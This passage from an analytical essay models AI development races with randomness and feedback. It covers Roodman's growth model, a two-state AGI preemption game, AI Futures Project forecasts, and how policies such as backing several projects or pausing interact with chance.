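Feedback makes a lead of a given size weaker evidence that the leader is the faster system. When gaps double every 1.4 years, a 21% gap at the outset grows to a tenfold gap in five years. The leader then has a 67% probability of being the faster system if the edge is 0.5, and 53% if it is 0.1. A system could therefore hold a decisive advantage while its backers had little reason to think it was the best.

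An early lead can be better evidence of which system will win than of which system is better. When two identical systems compete, the leader after one year is still ahead after five years in 53% of contests if κ is 0.5, 65% if κ is 0, and 79% if κ is −0.5.

### Random explosions

Models of superexponential growth that include chance already exist, though most describe a single growing system. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits one to the output of the world economy from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In its equation, growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, and shocks occur continually and affect everything that follows. Roodman thinks of the larger setbacks in his simulations as "statistical Black Deaths."

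Without randomness, such an economy reaches infinite size at a finite date, like a system in the urn when β is above 1. Adding randomness changes the date of this explosion but leaves it almost certain, though Roodman had hoped it would make the explosion possible instead of inevitable. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the fitted model gives a 1 in 100 million chance that the economy never explodes.

He ran twenty simulated histories, all starting from the same output of $1.6 billion. One exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE. If these were separate civilizations with the same laws of growth, luck alone would have put the first at least 8,000 years ahead of the last. Real rivals trade with and copy each other, so this shows only how far luck could separate rivals that have no contact.

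Starting from 2019, the median explosion date, when output in the model becomes infinite, is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives 2047 as the median. He doesn't think output will actually become infinite, and he contrasts the result with the conventional view that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. The model fits some periods badly. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, with output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 all above the 90th percentile of its predictions. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than predicted.

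Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI research in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their model, improvements of random size each multiply the system's capability, and they arrive faster as capability rises. As in Roodman's model, chance affects only when an explosion happens, not whether it does. For one family of improvement sizes, the waiting time until the explosion follows a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the late side.

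They also find that the relative uncertainty about the remaining time does not shrink as the explosion approaches, even for someone who knows every parameter. If the forecast is "12 months, give or take 6" now, it will be something like "2 months, give or take 1" later. They say their results are not forecasts of AI development.

A lead of a given number of months becomes safer as the finish gets closer. Suppose each project's remaining time independently follows a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of half its average. If the leader needs an average of 12 months and its rival 14, the rival finishes first 42% of the time. If the leader needs an average of 2 months and the rival 4, the rival finishes first only 17% of the time. A forecaster could then name the winner with some confidence shortly before the finish, when little time is left to use the information.

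### How forecasts of the race treat rivals

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) also includes random growth in its model of two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks). But the model gives AGI a single value V, the same for both states, which follows geometric Brownian motion. A lucky year raises V for both, so neither can pull ahead by luck, and the leader is the state that deploys first.

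The random process doesn't affect the main results either. Tan compares the payoffs of deploying first and of letting the rival do so. If deployment costs I, succeeds with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D, then in a winner-takes-all race

- the first to deploy expects πV − (1 − π)·D − I
- the other expects −(1 − π)·D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and each state prefers to deploy first once V exceeds I/π. With I = 10, π = 50% and D = 100, that threshold is 20, but deploying has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 120. If V is 60, the first to deploy expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50, so both rush to deploy even though both would be better off if neither did. A larger D widens the range of V in which this happens, because it raises the second threshold but not the first.

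Neither threshold contains the volatility σ or the average growth rate. Tan notes this and says that the random process represents uncertainty about technology and would matter for working out when to deploy or how much waiting is worth. Standard theory says that uncertainty can make waiting valuable, but Tan argues that waiting offers no protection here because whoever waits suffers the disaster anyway.

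If the value of AGI varied randomly and separately for each state, the rush to deploy could start later. Suppose one state's AGI is worth 60 and its rival's only 10. The rival gains nothing by deploying below 20, so the leader could use the time for safety research, which in Tan's model makes success more likely. The rush would begin only when chance raised the rival's value close to 20.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will replace all human coders at the leading AI project, and how quickly superintelligence will follow. The modelers run many simulations with different parameter values, so the spread of outcomes reflects their uncertainty about those values. In 38% of the simulations, better research judgment is enough on its own to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. After adjusting the results by judgment, Eli Lifland, one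 of the modelers, puts the median date for replacing human coders in mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it happens by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it happens in 2085 or later.

Such a forecast covers a great deal of uncertainty, but it follows the computing power and staff of one project, so it can't show whether another project will overtake that one. Kokotajlo, who also works on the model, wonders whether it should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the trend. That would add a shock partway through the forecast, and in a model with several projects, the one that found the new paradigm would gain a lead.

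The AI Futures Project chose the size of the lead in its scenarios. *AI 2027* puts the other companies 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. The group chose the one-month gap in its 2026 scenario because several companies were then competing for the lead, and Kokotajlo doesn't expect any company to get as far ahead as OpenBrain did in *AI 2027*.

In the random walk, the leader's chance of staying ahead depends heavily on the size of its initial lead. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch's index, a one-month lead corresponds to about 1.2 times the effective computing power, a three-month lead to 1.7 times and a nine-month lead to 5 times. If gaps double every 1.4 years and σ is 0.5, the probability that the leader is still ahead of an equally good rival after five years is 60% with a one-month lead, 78% with three months and 99% with nine months. With a one-month lead, a story in which another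 company wins would be almost as plausible as the published one.

Chance acts only at the finish in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and not at all within a run of the RAND simulations.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a table of numbers to describe how much each laboratory's progress contributes to its own later progress and to that of other laboratories. The gaps between laboratories that share little widen over successive cycles because some are better at turning progress into more progress, an advantage this report calls a growth edge.

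This kind of table also distinguishes a takeoff in AI overall from a takeoff by one laboratory. Suppose each of two laboratories turns a unit of progress into 0.9 units of its own next cycle and 0.2 units of the other's. Each cycle then multiplies their total progress by 1.1, so it keeps growing although neither laboratory could sustain growth alone. Each cycle also multiplies the difference between them by 0.7, so the gap shrinks toward zero. Explosive growth can therefore occur without any one system becoming dominant.

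### Unknown parameters and future shocks

Roodman distinguishes "the randomness of history itself" from "the imprecision in our measurement of it," and his forecast includes both. For each simulated path, he draws slightly different parameters and then adds shocks along the way. He notes that this leaves out the possibility that the equation is wrong. Forecasts of an AI race also need to distinguish randomness from imprecise measurement, because the two call for different responses.

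Parameters such as β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) depend mostly on the technology, so they affect all the projects at once. They are little help in predicting which project will win, but they can determine whether any of them will dominate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the three catch-up rates in the first example are equally likely. The chance of a tenfold gap after five years is then the average of 0.1%, 15% and 79%, or 31%. Using only the average catch-up rate, which is zero, would give 15%. A single best guess therefore understates the danger in this case, because widening gaps raise the chance far more than closing gaps lower it.

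Measuring how fast gaps close could improve this forecast, moving it from 31% towards almost zero or towards 79%. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked how much a year of new data should narrow its forecast. The answer would be a good indication of how much of the spread comes from unknown parameters, because more data about the present will hardly narrow a forecast whose spread comes mainly from future shocks. Someone who knew every parameter in the first example exactly would still give each of the two identical systems a 50% chance of coming out ahead.

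The growth edge is also an unknown parameter, but it differs between projects, so a better estimate of it improves the forecast of which one will win.

### Backing one front-runner

According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), companies are already avoiding long commitments to one AI provider so that they can switch as the rankings change. The providers also have trouble forecasting their own growth. Anthropic, for example, reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early.

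If gaps between systems widen by themselves, an investor or government that wants to support the eventual winner faces a trade-off, because support has more effect early, when the winner is harder to predict. With κ = −0.5 and σ = 0.5, a system that starts 10% larger than its rival is ahead after five years only 55% of the time. If the systems start level, the one ahead after a year is also ahead after five years 79% of the time. But making a system 10% larger at the start has the same effect as making it 17% larger after a year, or 3.2 times as large after five years.

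If gaps close instead, the incentive reverses, and early support for a front-runner is largely wasted. With κ = 0.5, a 10% boost at the start is worth no more than a 6% boost a year later.

Backing several projects can be better than backing one. If three projects are level and equally good, a government that backs two has a two-in-three chance of backing the winner, compared with one in three if it backs only one. That advantage shrinks if splitting the money and chips leaves both projects smaller than the third, especially when feedback is strong. Spreading support also works better against random shocks than against uncertainty about which project is best. If one project has a large edge that a few months of study would reveal, the study may help more than backing a second project.

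### Acting early

A government could prevent dominance without knowing which system would win. Suppose it raises κ from −0.5 to 0, so that gaps no longer widen by themselves, for example by requiring the leader to share its advances. The chance of a tenfold gap after five years depends on when it acts.

| When gaps stop widening | Chance of a tenfold gap after 5 years |
|---|---|
| At the start | 15% |
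| After 1 year | 17% |
| After 2 years | 29% |
| After 3 years | 48% |
| Never | 79% |

In this example, waiting a year worsens the forecast by only two percentage points, so it would make sense to spend that year finding out whether gaps are widening. Waiting through the second and third years worsens it much more. These timings depend on the assumed doubling time of 1.4 years. If everything went ten times faster, with the same shocks per unit of progress, the period in which waiting does little harm would last about five weeks instead of a year.

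A leader may also want to use its lead to pause and work on safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats a lead as time to respond before the follower catches up. A follower that does most of its own research catches up faster than one that depends on copying, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. For example, a follower that closes one unit of the gap a year through its own research needs one year to close a gap of one unit. A follower that starts at the same speed but gets half of that speed from copying needs about 1.4 years.

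Chance makes it uncertain how long a leader can stop before a rival catches up. Suppose the leader stops with a three-month lead, and its rival keeps advancing at the recent pace of Epoch's index with σ = 0.5. The rival typically needs about three months to draw level, but it has a 25% chance of doing so within two. A leader that planned to use all three months would often run out of time, while one that needed only a month would almost always have enough.
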